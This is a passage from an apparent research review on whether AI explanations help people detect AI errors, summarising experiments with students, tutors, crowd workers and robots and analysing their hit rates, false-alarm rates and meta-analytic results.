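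| Students saw | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Chose the right answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations made students more accurate both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Following the AI more often can't explain this, since that would only help when it was right. Students who read these explanations were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. No group worked without the AI, so we don't know whether they also did better than students would have alone.

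Even so, they left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. That share is an upper limit on F, because a student could reject the AI's wrong answer and then pick another wrong one. The limit was 52.5% with the model's explanations and 72.5% with the answer alone.

The improvement on wrong answers is less certain than the improvement overall. Each figure in that column comes from 80 judgements, so the gain of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of about 15 points. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, which is probably a copying mistake, so its significance test for error correction is hard to rely on.

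This result could fit the idea about the effort of checking. The argument is on the page, and a student can check a sentence about it far faster than they can analyse four options from scratch. But the paper doesn't report how long anyone took, so it doesn't measure that effort directly. The result is also slightly awkward for Fok and Weld, who list an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, on logical reasoning with written reasons, among those where explanations did not allow verification. The expert explanations in the new study came from that experiment, and they did much worse than the model's.

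One likely reason is that the researchers had asked the model for one or two sentences on *every* option, along with its confidence in each. Even when its answer was wrong, its explanation therefore included a sentence about the right one, which may have helped students solve the question as well as check the AI. This is closer to a two-sided explanation than to a one-sided justification. Form is also a coarse category, since accuracy differed by 17 points between two short prose explanations.

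The probabilities did little to help students judge the answers because ChatGPT-5 often reported very high confidence in wrong ones.

### Visual puzzles

The same researchers ran two experiments using puzzles where one shape is missing from a grid and the goal is to choose which of eight options completes the pattern. Explanations didn't help in these experiments.

In the first, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, either text or a heat map. After they saw the answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence barely changed (3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale). After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose to 3.81, but their accuracy did not improve (48.8%).

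In the second, 100 students worked in five groups. Those without AI got 24.6% right, and the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them. Students with written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the probability of each option. That difference was borderline (p = 0.055), and the two groups saw answers from different models on different sets of puzzles, so the gap is weak evidence that the written explanations did harm.

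Prose may suit verbal tasks and not visual ones, but the studies also used different models, which could explain the difference in results. A reader who is told that the number of triangles increases along each row has to go back to the picture and count, which may take as long as solving the puzzle. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the puzzle explanations, sometimes had so much trouble counting shapes that the researchers put the counts in its instructions. Its explanations may have failed simply because it interpreted the pictures poorly. The chest X-ray results agree with the puzzle results, but they may also reflect a flaw in the text, which tended to support the AI's suggestion even when that was wrong.

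### Tutors and crowd workers

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of supervisors, 47 trained tutors and 48 crowd workers. Both groups first studied guidelines for praising students well, such as praising effort rather than talent. They then judged whether tutors' messages followed the guidelines, with and without recommendations from GPT-4, which was right 80% of the time. Some recommendations came with written reasoning, some with highlighted words, and some with both.

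The paper reports errors separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, so H, F, d′ and c can be calculated from them.

| Group and support | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, recommendation only | 79.4% | 66.0% | 0.41 | −0.62 |
| Crowd workers, recommendation only | 86.6% | 75.5% | 0.42 | −0.90 |
| Tutors, written reasoning | 84.4% | 75.0% | 0.34 | −0.84 |
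| Crowd workers, written reasoning | 88.5% | 79.7% | 0.37 | −1.02 |

Judging by Chen and colleagues' figures, tutors and crowd workers were equally good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but tutors were less inclined to accept the AI's advice. This seems a plainer explanation than the paradox of expertise that Chen and colleagues describe, in which experienced tutors override correct advice and so do worse than novices. With an AI that is right four times in five, accepting more recommendations is the better policy if both kinds of mistake matter equally. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the tutors would catch about 19 more errors than the crowd workers but reject about 58 more correct ones. Their caution would be the better policy if accepting an error did more than three times as much harm as rejecting a correct recommendation.

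The tutors were not experts at this task either. Without AI, they were right 69.6% of the time, which was not detectably different from the crowd workers' 71.4%. The tutors were also 17 years younger on average, so their scepticism may have had nothing to do with their training. Morrison and colleagues' test of bird knowledge was a better way to identify people with the relevant skill.

Written reasoning made both groups more likely to accept the AI's recommendations. Across the whole experiment, it significantly raised acceptance of both wrong and right recommendations, while highlighting had no significant effect on either. None of the explanations improved accuracy, and people took 10 to 13 seconds per message with an explanation, compared with 6 or 7 without. In terms of the earlier formula, the written reasoning added time without making the recommendation easier to check.

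The recommendations themselves may have made people somewhat worse at telling when the AI was right. Without AI, people's own answers matched GPT-4's in about 76% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.65. When people saw its recommendations, d′ was about 0.4, a drop only just larger than chance would explain. Accuracy still rose slightly, because the AI was usually right.

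### People with and without a background in AI

In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) showed three robots to 96 students on an AI course and 53 people who knew nothing about AI or programming. All three robots made the same moves to cross a field of boulders and a river of lava and fetch supplies. One gave reasons for each move in ordinary language. Another only announced the move, as in "I will move right". The third displayed the unlabelled numbers its program used to choose between moves.

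The preference for the robot that gave reasons was much stronger among the AI students than among people without that background. The students ranked it first on all five questions, which covered confidence, intelligence, friendliness, how understandable the robot was and whether it deserved a second chance after failing. Friendliness was the only question on which the other group clearly preferred it to the robot that announced its moves. Their answers to the other four showed no detectable difference between the two robots.

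The AI students also ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves. They couldn't have known what the numbers meant, and the robots behaved identically. Technical training seems to have made unexplained numbers more impressive to them. Participants didn't have to accept or reject any decisions, so the experiment can't show whether either group would have caught more errors. It does suggest that developers who test explanations on their colleagues will misjudge what other people find convincing.

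### People who enjoy effortful thinking

Psychologists use the term "need for cognition" for how much a person enjoys thinking hard. It could explain why people respond differently to explanations, because someone who enjoys checking should find it less of a burden and do more of it.

Experiments haven't consistently found that explanations help people with a high need for cognition more than others. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, among people who saw explanations, those with high and low need for cognition were equally accurate. They mention that the maze experiments also found no effect of need for cognition on over-reliance, although the mazes may have been so hard that almost everyone gave up and followed the AI. Other experiments they review had mixed results. In one on nutrition, people with a high need for cognition learned more from explanations, but they saw no recommendation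 they could simply copy.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, then combined part of the loan data with an experiment on screening job candidates, for a total of 242 people. They compared charts of factor weights for the individual case with model-centred explanations, which were anchor rules for loans and summaries of the model's general behaviour for jobs. When the AI was right, people were more accurate with the factor weights. They had only two choices, so they followed correct advice more often.

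When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, factor weights made people with a low need for cognition less likely to copy its answer and people with a high need for cognition more likely to. Perhaps the second group studied the chart closely and convinced themselves the answer was right. But the finding comes from 133 decisions and is only just significant (p = 0.041). The percentages in the text also don't match the paper's regression table, so only the direction of the effect is usable. It would be premature to give different employees different explanations based on this finding.

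### What the meta-analyses pool

A meta-analysis averages the effects found in many experiments, which should help when single studies are this small. In an early one, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues found that people with explained AI advice made better decisions than people working alone, but no better than people who saw the AI's predictions without explanations, so the benefit came from the advice. They also saw signs that people and AI together do better with text than with other kinds of data, which is at least consistent with the law-school result.

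*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision, and in tasks where the AI alone was better than the person alone. Where the person was better, the combination tended to beat both.

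They also compared AI that gave an explanation with AI that gave none, and found no detectable difference. Neither meta-analysis gives separate averages for rules, narratives and stated values, so neither shows which form is best.

An average close to zero can also result from large effects in opposite directions. Pooling the law-school questions with the visual puzzles would give a moderate average benefit that matches neither task. These averages also measure only overall performance. A meta-analysis of explanation form would need H and F from every experiment and a measure of how hard the answers were to check.
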